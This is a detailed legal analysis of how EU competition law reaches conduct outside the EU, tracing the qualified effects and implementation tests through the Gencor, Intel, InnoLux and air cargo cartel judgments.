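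It then added the sales of Amplats, which was not a party to the merger. Amplats had approximately 35% to 50% of sales in western Europe, and together with the merged company it would have had as much as 65%. Amplats's sales mattered because the Commission's case was that the merger would let both members of the duopoly raise prices, so a European buyer could lose from it without ever buying from Implats or LPD. The Commission also argued that the price of platinum in Europe was the world price, so if that rose, all platinum sold in Europe would cost more.

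The world price was also better evidence than the 20% figure, which the Commission itself treated with caution. The place of the first sale was a poor guide to where the metal would be used. LPD sold platinum in the United Kingdom to Mitsubishi, which resold it to customers in Japan. General Motors, Implats' largest customer, bought its platinum in North America and resold it to its subsidiaries in the Community.

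In paragraph 98 the Court rejected the argument that other regions had more at stake. Because the merger would substantially affect competition within the common market, the Community could control it even though it also affected other parts of a world market. The test therefore depends on how much competition in Europe would suffer, regardless of the effects elsewhere. A higher platinum price harms a European manufacturer just as much if Japanese jewellers also pay more.

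Some of the writers Darmon discussed would have given jurisdiction only to the state most affected. In this case that would probably have been Japan, and European buyers would have had to rely on the Japanese authorities for protection. The disadvantage of the Court's approach is that several authorities can have jurisdiction over the same merger, and one prohibition may be enough to stop it everywhere.

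The duration of an effect matters as well as its size. The Court noted in paragraph 96 that the duopoly would have been "lasting". Gencor argued that a transitory effect cannot be substantial, but the Court did not decide that question because it had already found that "medium term" referred to when dominance would begin, not when it would end. Leaving the question open did not matter for a permanent merger, but it makes *Gencor* a less useful precedent for conduct that lasts six months or a year.

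### Foreseeable

In a single sentence, the General Court found it foreseeable that a dominant duopoly in the world market would also significantly impede competition in the Community, because the Community was an integral part of that market.

This standard is objective, whereas Judge Hand required intention in *Alcoa*. The General Court made no finding about what Gencor and Lonrho intended for Europe, though the Commission's decision contains some evidence of their plans for the market in general. A circular to Lonrho's shareholders explained that the two companies had failed to agree on expanding LPD and that the merger would align their interests. The Commission concluded that controlling capacity growth seemed to be a main objective of the deal.

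Foreseeability is easy to establish when a market is worldwide, since any large supplier knows that Europeans are among the buyers. It would be harder to establish if, for example, high transport costs normally kept a product out of Europe and only an unexpected shortage brought it there.

The Court did not specify who must be able to foresee the effect. In merger control this hardly matters, because the Commission examines the deal in advance and has to predict its consequences. But the Commission usually investigates a cartel after it has begun, when it can see what happened. The fair test is then what the companies could have expected when they made their agreement. Otherwise they could be fined under the law of a place they had no reason to think the agreement would affect.

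### A limit as well as an extension

Ryngaert accepts in Unijuris that effects-based jurisdiction can overreach, but argues that the three criteria can restrain it and did so in *Gencor*. Without them, the Merger Regulation could have applied to any foreign merger that met the turnover thresholds.

Broberg reports having shown in an earlier book that a merger between two non-Community companies can meet the turnover thresholds without producing any appreciable effects in the Community. Gencor and Lonrho's turnover figures support this, since the companies would have met the same thresholds if they had merged two cement works that sold only to builders in Johannesburg. The regulation would apply to such a merger on its terms, but under the reasoning in paragraph 90, applying it would not be justified in international law.

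The more strictly a court applies the criteria, the more they restrain jurisdiction, and in *Gencor* they excluded nothing. Huizing contrasts the Advocates General's consistent calls for restraint in applying the test with later judgments that seem to require little restraint.

For agreements, the Commission can also rely on the implementation test, which contains none of these criteria. Huizing notes that some scholars therefore think an unqualified implementation test could reach further than the qualified effects test. If a company sold a single tonne of pulp in Hamburg at a cartel price, it would have implemented the cartel there, although the effect on the European market might be trivial. The qualified effects test therefore limits the Commission's jurisdiction over agreements only where the implementation test does not already establish it.

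### From mergers to agreements

*Gencor* was about a merger, and paragraph 90 refers only to a "proposed concentration", the EU term for a merger or a similar change of control. Ryngaert thought in 2015 that the General Court might not have meant to replace *Wood Pulp*, and that the effects test might apply to international mergers while the implementation test continued to apply to cartels. He reasoned that a merger between companies that trade on a world market almost inevitably has repercussions in the EU.

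That is true, but a worldwide cartel among the same companies would have similar repercussions. If Gencor, Lonrho and Amplats had simply agreed to produce less platinum, the world price would have risen and European buyers would have paid it. Ryngaert himself adds that the Commission routinely refers to effects when it asserts jurisdiction over foreign cartels. The test's history is another reason not to confine it to mergers. Mayras and Darmon both proposed it for price-fixing, and the General Court derived it from public international law rather than from the Merger Regulation.

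The courts have since moved away from the division that Ryngaert suggested. In 2014 the General Court applied the three criteria to the conduct of Intel, the US chipmaker, and in 2017 the Court of Justice endorsed the test. But not everything in *Gencor* may apply equally well to an agreement. In that case, the court relied on a "lasting alteration" to the structure of the market to find that the effect was immediate. It added in paragraph 106 that jurisdiction over mergers is founded above all on the need to prevent harmful market structures, not to control possible abuses directly. Article 101 concerns what companies agree to do, and most agreements leave the parties as separate companies that can compete again when the agreement ends.

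In one respect, an agreement meets the criterion of immediacy more easily than a merger does. Gencor could argue that higher prices depended on decisions nobody had yet taken, whereas companies that fix a price have already taken the decision, and the harm follows if they keep to it. But an agreement may collapse before it has much effect, because a member of a cartel can often gain by secretly undercutting the others. After the merger, LPD would no longer have been a separate competitor able to do so.

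The size and duration of the effect are harder to establish for a temporary agreement. Suppose that instead of merging, Gencor and Lonrho had agreed in 1996 that LPD would not expand for one year. The agreement would have restricted competition between them from the first day. But Russia was still selling from its stocks, and European buyers might have noticed no difference in price that year. If new capacity took several years to build, the agreement would have reduced the supply of platinum only later, perhaps after the Russian stocks had run out, and only until LPD caught up. The harm would have been foreseeable, but delayed and temporary.

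*Gencor* supports the Commission's position on the delay, but less so on the short duration. The best argument for jurisdiction would be that a year of higher prices on a fifth of world demand is a large loss, whatever happens afterwards. Gencor and Lonrho could reply that one producer's delayed expansion would barely change the world price. A court would need evidence about the quantities involved, because the agreement's short duration would not decide the question either way.

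A temporary agreement can also have lasting effects. If Gencor and Lonrho had agreed to stop supplying an independent European refiner for a year, and the refiner had gone bankrupt, its customers would still have had one supplier fewer after the agreement expired. That would have changed the structure of the market, much like the merger in *Gencor*. A permanent agreement not to expand LPD would also come close to the merger in its effect on output, even though Gencor and Lonrho would have remained separate companies. The qualified effects test therefore depends less on a deal's legal form than on how long its effects last and how easily competitors can reverse them.

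## What did the Intel case add?

The Court of Justice first accepted the qualified effects test in 2017, in *Intel*, 29 years after it decided *Wood Pulp* without it. The case concerned Article 102 TFEU, the EU rule against abuse of a dominant position, which a company can break without any agreement with a competitor. Most of Intel's conduct had obvious links to Europe, and by the time the case reached the Court, the dispute about jurisdiction concerned only two deals with a Chinese computer maker.

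### Two deals with Lenovo

Intel is an American company that makes x86 processors, the chips that run Windows computers. It held around 70% or more of this market between 1997 and 2007, according to *Opinion of Advocate General Wahl* (Wahl, 2016), the Advocate General's advice to the Court of Justice in the case. By the end of that period, its only significant competitor was AMD, also American. AMD complained to the Commission in 2000, and in May 2009 the Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion for a campaign to exclude AMD from the market between October 2002 and December 2007.

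The Commission identified eight practices and treated them as a single and continuous infringement, one long breach consisting of several acts with a common aim. Five were rebates or payments that rewarded companies for dealing only, or almost only, in Intel's chips. The other three were naked restrictions, the Commission's term for payments to computer makers to delay, cancel or limit products containing AMD's chips. Intel made such payments to HP, Acer of Taiwan and Lenovo of China.

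Lenovo had a deal of each kind with Intel. In 2006 Intel paid it to postpone, and finally cancel, the worldwide launch of two notebook models with AMD chips. In a June 2006 e-mail quoted by EUbusiness, a Lenovo executive reported that the deal was based on "our assumption to not launch" an AMD notebook. In 2007 Intel gave Lenovo rebates whose level depended on Lenovo buying all its notebook processors from Intel. As long as Lenovo kept to this second deal, it could not sell a notebook with an AMD chip anywhere, even though the deal did not cancel any particular product.

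Intel delivered the chips for both deals in China, where Lenovo built its computers. Intel first disputed the Commission's jurisdiction over its dealings with all five computer makers based outside the EU, then only over those with Acer and Lenovo, and on appeal only over those with Lenovo. The Court of Justice therefore never had to consider jurisdiction over Intel's deal with HP, which had agreed to delay an AMD business desktop by six months specifically in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

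Intel had not raised the objection during the Commission's investigation, and the 2009 decision did not expressly discuss jurisdiction under international law. This may explain why the courts had so little evidence about how the Lenovo deals had affected Europe.

### The General Court on a product that never arrived

Intel argued that the Commission had to prove both implementation in the EU and qualified effects there. The General Court held in 2014 that either was enough. The court's explanation of the "mere sale" sentence in *Gencor* also supports the cautious reading of it.

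The court first held that the Commission need not prove actual effects to apply EU law to conduct abroad. The Commission's task is to protect competition against threats, so it may intervene even if a threat never materialises. Intel had argued that jurisdiction required this proof even if a finding of abuse did not. The court agreed that the two questions were separate but rejected the requirement. If Lenovo had taken the money in 2006 and launched the notebooks anyway, the Commission could still have relied on the effects the deal was capable of having.

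The court had Lenovo's sales forecasts for the two notebooks. In the last quarter of 2006, Lenovo had planned to sell 5,400 of one model and 4,250 of the other in the EMEA region. Intel suggested that all of them might have gone to buyers outside the EEA. The court dismissed this as speculation because the EEA is a very important part of the region and nothing indicated that Lenovo had meant to exclude it.

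Intel argued that any effect in Europe was not immediate, because it sold chips in Asia and an independent company then sold the computers. The court replied that Intel had paid for conduct that directly concerned those computers. Postponing a launch worldwide makes the product unavailable in Europe for that period, which the court called a direct effect rather than a "knock-on effect". It reasoned similarly about the 2007 rebates, because a company that buys only Intel chips makes no notebooks with anyone else's. The effects were foreseeable because Intel had intended them.

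The criterion of substantiality caused more difficulty. The court admitted that the number of Lenovo computers was "modest", and the Commission had admitted the same about Acer's. The court held that these small numbers did not matter because the Commission could rely on the single and continuous infringement as a whole. Intel's own adviser calculated that the whole infringement had affected about 14% of the world market on average. The infringement could also have weakened Intel's only significant competitor, and the court, citing *Gencor*, treated that potential change in market structure as a substantial effect too.

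The General Court did not need to consider implementation, but did so "for the sake of completeness". Intel argued that *Wood Pulp* required direct sales into the EU by the company concerned. The court held that direct sales were only one way of implementing a practice. Intel's payments came with a condition that its customers were to carry out worldwide, including in the EEA. The court concluded in paragraph 307 that a customer implements the restriction in the EEA by refraining from selling a computer model there for a certain period.

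In Acer's case there was also some evidence of activity in the region, since an e-mail recorded that someone at Acer had been told to drop the AMD chip and would do so in EMEA. The court mentioned no such evidence for Lenovo and applied the reasoning in paragraph 307, so Lenovo's failure to put the notebooks on sale in Europe was enough.

*Wood Pulp* and *Gencor* had left open whether companies can implement an agreement in the EU by not selling something there. The General Court answered that they can, at least where a company that already sells in the EEA holds back one product for a time. But the court did not address the objection that a missing product is an effect in Europe rather than conduct there.

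### Wahl's objections

In October 2016 Advocate General Wahl recommended that the Court of Justice adopt the qualified effects test but allow Intel's appeal on jurisdiction. He thought the General Court had chosen the right tests but misapplied both.

Wahl wanted an effects test partly because, he wrote, if implementation were the only basis for jurisdiction, EU law could not reach omissions such as refusals to deal or boycotts, even if they restricted competition within the internal market. In his view, a company implements conduct in the EU only if one of the "essential constituent elements" of that conduct takes place there. This reading is much closer to the ordinary meaning of "implement" than the one in paragraph 307 of the General Court's judgment.

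Wahl then reasoned that, because the Commission had accused Intel alone of abusing a dominant position, Intel's own conduct had to take place in the EEA. He said the General Court had identified no such conduct and had relied instead on the behaviour of a customer. If that were enough, he warned, almost any conduct could come within the Commission's jurisdiction, however remote its connection with the EU. He was also unpersuaded by the argument that Intel knew Lenovo sold notebooks in Europe.

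This objection depends heavily on the Commission's choice of Article 102. Wahl accepted that if the Commission had accused Intel and Lenovo together of infringing Article 101, the General Court would have been right to ask whether either of them was meant to implement their agreement in the EEA. Lenovo would then have been a party to the infringement rather than a customer whose behaviour the court attributed to Intel.

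On effects, Wahl argued that the General Court should have asked whether the two deals could immediately or directly diminish AMD's ability to compete within the internal market. He accepted that the deals had influenced Lenovo's decisions about which chips to buy and which notebooks to sell, but said this was not enough because most commercial agreements influence the parties' decisions. He also criticised the court for expecting Intel to show that none of the notebooks would have gone to the EEA, when the Commission had to prove that some might have.

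His criticism of the General Court's reasoning on substantiality was more fundamental. He wrote that the concept of a single and continuous infringement is a procedural rule that makes it easier for competition authorities to prove long-running breaches, and that it does not extend the treaty's prohibitions. But the General Court had combined two foreign deals that might each have fallen outside Article 102 with conduct inside the EU, and found that together they had a substantial effect.

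Wahl concluded that on the General Court's reasoning, any anticompetitive effect of the Lenovo deals in the EEA was "rather hypothetical, speculative and unsubstantiated". He was criticising the reasoning and did not rule out jurisdiction. He doubted that a few thousand computers over a short period could be enough, but he thought the deals might have had a significant impact on AMD's continuing capacity to develop and make processors for the whole world. The revenue AMD lost in China might have paid to develop chips that it would have sold in the EEA. If the Commission had shown this, it would have had a good case for jurisdiction based on the Lenovo deals alone, without anyone having to decide how many of the notebooks Lenovo meant to sell in the EEA.

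### What the Court of Justice accepted

In its *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* of 6 September 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with jurisdiction in a few pages and rejected all of Intel's arguments on it.

The Court started from the purpose of Articles 101 and 102, which is to prevent companies from limiting competition within the internal market, whether together or alone. It recalled *Béguelin*, where the agreement was "operative" inside the common market. Huizing points out that the authentic French text of *Béguelin* says the agreement produced its effects there (*produit ses effets*). On that wording, the Court came close to an effects test as early as 1971.

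The Court next recalled that the implementation test in *Wood Pulp* was meant to prevent evasion of EU competition law. In paragraph 45 it held that the qualified effects test "pursues the same objective", because it prevents conduct outside the EU from harming competition inside it. The Court therefore rejected Intel's argument that only implementation could justify jurisdiction.

This argument is thin. Two tests can serve the same purpose without international law permitting both, and on international law the Court only adopted the General Court's formula from *Gencor*. Huizing finds it disappointing that the Court spent only a few sentences on an issue it had avoided for decades, while at least four Advocates General had argued for the test at length. The conclusion is better supported than the judgment suggests. Wahl had pointed out that many other jurisdictions apply an effects test,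 and that US law since 1982 has required a "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable" effect for most foreign conduct, a standard very close to the European one.

*Intel* was an Article 102 case, but the Court's reasoning covers Article 101 as well. The Court described the purpose of both articles together, relied on two judgments about agreements, and held in general terms that the test can justify applying "EU competition law", so it would be hard to confine the test to abuse of dominance.

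On the Lenovo deals, the Court held in paragraph 51 that considering the "probable effects" of conduct on competition is enough to satisfy the foreseeability criterion. In paragraph 52, it accepted that Intel's conduct was "capable of" producing an immediate effect in the EEA. These standards differ, because a deal with a one-in-ten chance of keeping a product out of Europe is capable of doing so but probably will not. The difference did not affect the outcome in *Intel*, because Lenovo had planned sales in the region and Intel had paid it to cancel them. In a closer case, companies will want to argue that an effect must be probable, not merely possible.

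The Court reasoned that the effect could be immediate because Intel's strategy aimed to keep every Lenovo notebook with an AMD chip off the market, including in the EEA. The Court did not mention Wahl's distinction between the effect on Lenovo's choices and the effect on AMD's ability to compete. It also ignored a 2014 judgment in the *InnoLux* cartel case. Intel had cited that judgment because the General Court considered the link with the internal market too weak when a cartel first sold components to unrelated buyers outside the EEA.

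Intel also argued that the Lenovo deals had negligible effects. The Court replied that the deals were part of an overall strategy to deny AMD access to the most important sales channels, a point Intel did not dispute in its appeal. The Court concluded that it was right to consider Intel's conduct as a whole, because doing otherwise would lead to an "artificial fragmentation" of a comprehensive campaign into separate acts, some of which might escape EU jurisdiction.

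The Court did not rule on implementation, because the General Court had examined it only for completeness and an error on that point could not have changed the result. This left open whether a customer implements a restriction in the EEA by not selling something there. The Court also set aside the 2014 judgment for a reason unrelated to jurisdiction, which weakens paragraph 307 as a precedent. The General Court's reasoning is still worth citing, but a company challenging it could repeat Wahl's arguments.

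The finding on effects is the safer authority for delayed launches. The Court of Justice has accepted that a deal made and performed in Asia can have an immediate and foreseeable effect in the EEA if it keeps a product off the European market. It has not decided how many units or how long a delay would make that effect substantial if the deal were assessed on its own.

Kluwer Competition Law Blog (2017) presents the judgment as confirming the Commission's long reach and rejecting Wahl's advice to take a narrower approach. That is a fair description of the outcome, but the Court followed Wahl's advice to endorse the qualified effects test. It rejected his insistence on applying the test separately to each piece of conduct.

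### Judging the strategy as a whole

Suppose a dominant manufacturer pays twenty foreign retailers to stop stocking a competitor's product, and each deal costs the competitor 0.5% of its European sales. No single deal has a substantial effect in Europe, but together they take away a tenth of those sales. If a court examined the deals one at a time, the manufacturer could avoid EU law by dividing a large deal into small ones. The General Court gave this reason in 2014 when it held that companies must not escape the competition rules by combining several practices with the same objective.

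The risk of evasion is a clearer reason to add up small deals than to attach a foreign deal, such as Intel's with Lenovo, to European conduct that the law already covers. The Commission already had jurisdiction over most of Intel's campaign, including its payments to a large European electronics retailer, and Intel did not deny this. If the Court had left out the Lenovo deals, Intel would still have had to answer for the rest.

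In *Extraterritorial Jurisdiction, Antitrust, and the EU Intel Case* (*Fordham International Law Journal*, 2019), Fox argues that the Court claimed to apply the qualified effects test but actually applied a third test. She notes that there seems to have been no fact-finding to show that the Lenovo deals themselves would have immediate and substantial effects in the EEA. In her view, the "hidden holding" is that if EU law covers a strategy, it also covers foreign conduct that is an integral part of that strategy and may affect the EEA. She calls this a "qualified effects extension".

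Fox considers Wahl's opinion truer to the existing law and more transparent than either judgment, but she supports the extension after setting out five reasons for it and five against. She argues that a multinational company may make components in one country, assemble the product in a second and sell it in a third, so an authority that looks only at its own part of the strategy may miss the harm. The Lenovo deals were part of Intel's global strategy in a concentrated world market, and Intel could have complied with both EU and US law. Fox adds that authorities can accommodate other countries' interests when they decide on remedies.

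There are also serious arguments against a wide reach. International law, as most states apply it, requires the conduct in question to have an immediate, substantial and foreseeable effect, and states have not agreed to anything wider. Companies subject to a hundred authorities may innovate less. The EU and the United States also disagree more about the rules on dominant companies than about any other part of competition law, so a wide reach is more likely to cause conflict there than in cartel cases, where most countries condemn the same conduct.

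Zelger acknowledges the criticism that the Court assessed different sets of conduct together, including conduct with a very tenuous link to the EU, but considers its reasoning sound in light of other concepts in EU competition law. She also welcomes the test as a response to a global economy and digital markets.

When courts decide whether an abuse may affect trade between member states, they consider contracts together rather than in isolation. The General Court held that the same should apply to jurisdiction. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because the rule about trade between member states was not designed to settle how far EU law may reach into the affairs of the United States or China, whose governments have their own interests.

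Fox seems to describe accurately what the Court did. The Court asked whether the strategy as a whole had a substantial effect, and then applied the answer to the Lenovo deals. But it could probably have reached the same result without a third test. If the General Court had asked Wahl's question and found that losing Lenovo's business would weaken AMD everywhere, the ordinary criteria might have been enough, as Fox recognises in a footnote.

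The overall-strategy approach applies only if the Commission proves that the practices pursue a common objective. Intel did not contest the overall strategy when it appealed on jurisdiction, so the Court of Justice did not need to decide how closely foreign conduct must fit into one. Two unrelated foreign deals by the same company should still be judged separately, because they are not part of the same strategy.

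### The fines after 2017

The Court of Justice sent the case back because the General Court had not properly examined Intel's arguments about whether the rebates could exclude an equally efficient competitor. The litigation continued for another eight years. The dates and amounts below come from the judgments and the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Microprocessors market* (2025).

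| Date | Decision or judgment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2009 | Commission | Fine of €1.06 billion for eight practices |
| 12 June 2014 | General Court, T-286/09 | Intel's challenge dismissed |
| 6 September 2017 | Court of Justice, C-413/14 P | Jurisdiction confirmed; case sent back because of the rebates |
| 26 January 2022 | General Court, T-286/09 RENV | Findings on the five rebate practices and the whole fine annulled; findings on the naked restrictions left standing |
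| 22 September 2023 | Commission | New fine of €376,358,000 for the naked restrictions alone |
| 24 October 2024 | Court of Justice, C-240/22 P | Commission's appeal against the 2022 judgment dismissed |
| 10 December 2025 | General Court, T-1129/23 | 2023 decision upheld; fine reduced to €237,105,540 |

The 2007 Lenovo deal shows that EU jurisdiction over an agreement does not make the agreement unlawful. In 2017 the Court of Justice rejected Intel's objection to EU jurisdiction over the deal. In 2022 the General Court annulled the finding that the deal was unlawful, because the Commission had not adequately proved its case on the rebates. The finding against the 2006 deal survived, and Intel did not appeal against that part of the judgment.

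Intel raised jurisdiction again when it challenged the 2023 fine. It argued that the courts had found a substantial effect only by treating eight practices as a whole, and that five of the eight were no longer part of the case. Because only a modest number of Acer and Lenovo computers were still at issue, Intel said, the Commission should have shown that the naked restrictions were enough by themselves to have a substantial effect.

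The EU General Court's *Judgment of the General Court (Second Chamber)* (2025) rejects this argument without examining the effects of the three remaining practices. The finding on the naked restrictions, including the Commission's jurisdiction to make it, had become final. Intel had also expressly withdrawn its objections to jurisdiction when the case returned to the General Court after 2017. The court added that no judgment had removed the naked restrictions from the overall strategy against AMD, so the Commission only had to recalculate the fine.

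This answer is sound on procedure, but nobody has decided whether the Commission would have had jurisdiction over the Acer and Lenovo deals if it had accused Intel only of naked restrictions from the start. A company that faces a narrower case in future can make Intel's argument without these procedural obstacles.

The small number of computers did eventually help Intel when the General Court set the fine. The Commission had started from all of Intel's 2006 sales of desktop and notebook processors in the EEA, worth more than €2.9 billion, taken 4% of that figure and multiplied it by 3.16 for the length of the infringement. The court considered this lawful but used its power to set the amount itself and cut the fine by 37%. It gave more weight to the 12-month gap between HP's restrictions and Lenovo's, and to the relatively modest number of computers. Intel had put these at 8.2% of all the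 units in the original case. Either side could appeal on points of law within two months and ten days of notification, though the law firm Macfarlanes thought the litigation might finally be over.

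## How far have later cases extended the tests?

In *Intel*, the payments affected European buyers through only one company, Lenovo, whose two notebooks never reached them. Many components and services pass through more companies before they reach Europe. Two cartel cases, about LCD panels and air cargo, show how far along such chains EU competition law applies. The LCD case reached the Court of Justice in 2015, two years before the Court accepted the qualified effects test. The air cargo case ended in February 2026.

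### *InnoLux* and the panels inside other products

In 2010 the Commission fined six Korean and Taiwanese makers of LCD panels a total of €648.925 million for running a cartel. InnoLux's share was €300 million, which the General Court reduced to €288 million in 2014. The Court of Justice upheld the reduced fine in 2015 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court confirms the €288 million fine imposed on InnoLux*, 2015).

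The Commission divided the panel makers' sales into three groups. If InnoLux sells a panel to a television factory in Poland, that is a direct sale in the EEA. If it builds the panel into a monitor at its own factory in China and sells the monitor to a shop in Germany, that is a direct sale "through transformed products". If it sells the panel to an unrelated computer maker in China, whose laptops later go on sale in France, that is an indirect sale. Steptoe's *What sales to take into account when calculating EU cartel fines* explains that the Commission counted the first two groups when it set the fines. It left out indirect sales because it thought the fines were already high enough to deter.

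InnoLux objected to the inclusion of its monitors and other finished products. It had transferred its panels only within its own group, in Asia, and the cartel had not fixed the price of monitors. The General Court nevertheless upheld the Commission's approach in 2014. Huizing finds it surprising that the court relied only on the implementation test, since the Commission had also relied on effects.

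Advocate General Wathelet sided with InnoLux and argued that these sales met neither test. The internal sale of the panel took place outside the EEA, and the cartel had not covered the product that InnoLux then sold inside the EEA. Wathelet supported the qualified effects test in principle but wanted evidence that the sales met it, whereas the Commission had written only that effects could be "reasonably assumed". He warned that a broad reading of the EU's territorial reach could cause conflicts with foreign authorities and double penalties. According to Mondaq's *Court of Justice dismisses appeal in LCD panel cartel case*, he recommended cutting the fine to €173 million.

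The Court of Justice rejected this advice and called InnoLux's arguments about jurisdiction "irrelevant". The cartel's members, including InnoLux, had also implemented their worldwide cartel in the EEA by selling panels directly to independent buyers there, and nobody disputed that the Commission had jurisdiction over it. The Court treated which sales to count when calculating the fine as a separate question.

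On this reasoning, the Commission needs jurisdiction over the cartel, not over each sale. It uses sales figures to measure an infringement's economic importance, and a company that puts most of its panels into its own monitors would look like a minor participant if only panels sold separately counted. The Court accepted that InnoLux's internal sales were made outside the EEA and on a different market. But it held that the cartel price of the panels could still affect competition in the EEA through the finished products, and that leaving those products out of the figures would artificially minimise the infringement.

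That answers the question about fines coherently, but it does not address Wathelet's concern about double penalties, since an authority in Asia might count the same panels when it sets its own fine. *Calculating the Cartel Fine*, an article in *World Competition*, raises the same problem and warns of disproportionate penalties.

*InnoLux* leaves open whether the Commission has jurisdiction over a component cartel whose products reach Europe only inside other goods. Huizing notes that the Court did not say, and perhaps did not need to say, that the Commission could have acted without any sales of panels into the EEA. Without such sales, the Commission would have had to investigate the effects that it had only assumed.

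### A surcharge paid outside Europe

In the air cargo case, the parties did dispute jurisdiction. Airlines sell most of their cargo space to freight forwarders, which organise transport for the businesses sending or receiving goods (shippers). A forwarder pays the airline a rate per kilogram plus surcharges. From December 1999 to February 2006, a group of airlines coordinated a fuel surcharge and a security surcharge, the latter introduced after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They also agreed not to pay forwarders a commission on these surcharges.

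The Commission first fined the airlines in 2010, but the General Court annulled that decision in whole or in part because its reasoning was contradictory. In 2017 the Commission adopted a new decision against 19 carriers, with fines of €776 million.

The dispute was about the Commission's jurisdiction over cargo flown into the EEA. Nobody contested its jurisdiction over flights within the EEA or departing from it. When a forwarder in Hong Kong books space on a plane to Frankfurt, it buys the service and pays the surcharge in Hong Kong, and the airline sells nothing to a European customer.

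The EU General Court's *Judgment of the General Court* (2022) in British Airways' case quotes the few paragraphs in which the Commission defended its jurisdiction. The Commission claimed that the carriers had implemented the cartel in the EEA because they performed part of each inbound flight there and held many of their discussions there or with participants from there. It also gave three reasons for finding qualified effects: higher air transport prices make imported goods more expensive in the EEA, the cartel could affect other carriers that take goods onward from the European airports where foreign airlines land, and the inbound flights were part of a worldwide cartel.

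The General Court upheld jurisdiction on the basis of effects and did not examine implementation. The courts have therefore not decided whether a company that sells a service outside the EU but performs part of it inside the EU implements an agreement there.

The court relied on a chain of ordinary business decisions to show how a surcharge reaches a European importer. Suppose the airlines raise the fuel surcharge by 20 cents a kilogram, and a forwarder in Hong Kong is shipping 500 kilograms of machine parts to Stuttgart. The shipment now costs the forwarder €100 more. Because the surcharge is charged by weight, it adds to the forwarder's marginal cost, which forwarders normally use to set their prices, so the forwarder charges the shipper more. If the shipper is the buyer in Stuttgart, the extra cost has already reached the EEA. If the shipper is the seller in China, it will probably add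 the cost to the price of the parts.

The court held that the effect was foreseeable because the airlines should reasonably have expected each of these steps from practical experience. Experience also shows that price-fixing between competitors tends to raise prices. The joint refusal to pay commission made a rise in the surcharges more likely, since a commission would have acted as a discount on them.

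The carriers replied that competition might have lowered the basic rate enough to cancel out the higher surcharges, which economists call a waterbed effect. This could well have happened, because the carriers had not agreed on basic rates. But the court wanted evidence that it was likely, and Lufthansa had referred to expert opinions without producing them.

The carriers also argued that an effect is not immediate if it depends on what independent forwarders and shippers decide to charge. The General Court answered that a direct cause need not be the only cause. A forwarder that passes on its costs contributes to the effect in Europe but does not break the chain of causation, because companies normally do this.

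The court contrasted this with *Gencor*, where it said it had considered when the effect would be felt. That contrast is debatable, because the court in *Gencor* accepted a two-year wait by pointing to the market structure that the merger would directly create. But if "immediate" has both meanings, a company can still argue that an effect would come too late even when nothing interrupts the chain of causation.

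In finding the effect substantial, the court relied on the cartel's duration, the surcharges' application to all routes and the seriousness of price-fixing. It did not require a calculation of how much more European importers had paid. It added that the airlines had 34% of the world market in 2005 and that the surcharges made up a significant part of the price of freight. The Commission later put their share at roughly 10% to 14.5%. Lufthansa put the fuel surcharge at about 10% of what forwarders paid between 2000 and 2006, and at less than 5% in the first year.

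The court's use of duration matters because *Gencor* left open whether a temporary effect can be substantial. For legal reasons specific to air transport, the Commission applied EU competition law to flights between the EU and third countries only from May 2004, and the equivalent EEA rule to flights between the other EEA states and third countries only from May 2005. The infringement therefore lasted 21 months on the first group of routes and eight months on the second, and the court took these periods into account when it found the effect substantial. This gives only weak support to jurisdiction over an agreement that lasts less than a year, because the carriers had been coordinating surcharges for years and the eight-month period began only when the rules changed.

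### The appeals of 2026

Thirteen airlines or groups of airlines appealed. On 26 February 2026 the Court of Justice dismissed twelve of the appeals and reduced SAS's fines because of an error in calculating them, according to the press release *Airfreight cartel* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026).

Several carriers argued that the qualified effects test shows only that international law permits the EU to act, and that EU law also requires implementation. The argument had some basis in *Wood Pulp*, where the Court discussed the treaty and international law separately and mentioned implementation in both parts. *Opinion of Advocate General Rantos* (Rantos, 2024) rejects it. In Rantos's view, the treaty adds no second test of jurisdiction. It requires a restriction of competition within the internal market, which is part of deciding whether the companies broke the law. The Court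 reached the same result, confirming that the implementation and qualified effects tests are alternatives, so effects alone can be enough.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber) of 26 February 2026* (2026) sets out the Court's reasoning on Lufthansa's appeal. Lufthansa had reported the cartel and received a fine of zero, but still contested the finding that it had broken EU law on inbound routes.

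Lufthansa argued that the Commission had never properly analysed the cartel's effects on competition in Europe because it had classified the cartel as a restriction by object. The Court replied that jurisdiction and infringement are separate questions with different standards of proof, so establishing one does not establish the other. Even if an agreement restricts competition by object, the Commission must still identify foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the EEA to establish jurisdiction. It need not define the relevant market or work out what would have happened without the agreement, though it would have to do both to prove a restriction by effect.

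Jurisdiction and restriction by object are clearly separate questions in law, but Rantos acknowledged that the same facts may sometimes establish both. The Commission's case for jurisdiction depended on past experience that price-fixing raises prices, which is also the main reason for treating price-fixing as a restriction by object. An agreement on something other than price may not have such well-known consequences, and the Commission would then need other reasons to expect an effect in Europe.

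*Intel* had not settled whether effects must be "probable" or whether conduct need only be "capable of" producing them. The carriers also argued that an effect must be more likely than not. Rantos disagreed and thought it enough that the conduct was liable to have qualified effects, since it would be paradoxical to demand more proof for jurisdiction than for the infringement itself. He called the Commission's formulation "rather simplistic" and doubted that it would satisfy the standard for a restriction by effect or a damages claim. But he thought the Commission could presume the chain of price rises, at least at first, and leave the carriers to produce evidence against it.

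This is less paradoxical than he suggests. A state may reasonably need stronger grounds for applying its law to conduct abroad than for condemning the same conduct at home, because other governments also have an interest in the matter. In Lufthansa's case the Court repeated both phrases from *Intel* without putting a figure on "probable". It held that the General Court need not check whether forwarders and shippers had actually passed on the surcharge. It added that a loss is foreseeable if cartel members ought reasonably to expect it from practical experience, but not if it results from "an entirely extraordinary train of events".

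The Court took this definition from Advocate General Kokott's opinion in *Kone*, a case about damages claims against a cartel. The definition allows much longer causal chains than Mayras's version of the test, which excluded effects "at one stage removed". Two sets of independent companies can stand between an airline's surcharge and a European consumer. Lufthansa objected that causation cannot mark a clear limit to jurisdiction when supply chains are long and complex. The Court denied that the General Court had relied on merely indirect effects, but it did not say where the limit lies.

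The judgment adds little on what makes an effect substantial. The Court rejected Lufthansa's arguments on this point largely because they challenged findings of fact, which it does not review on appeal, or rested on a misreading of the General Court's judgment. A future defendant could still argue before the General Court that a cost is too small a part of the final price to have a substantial effect in Europe.

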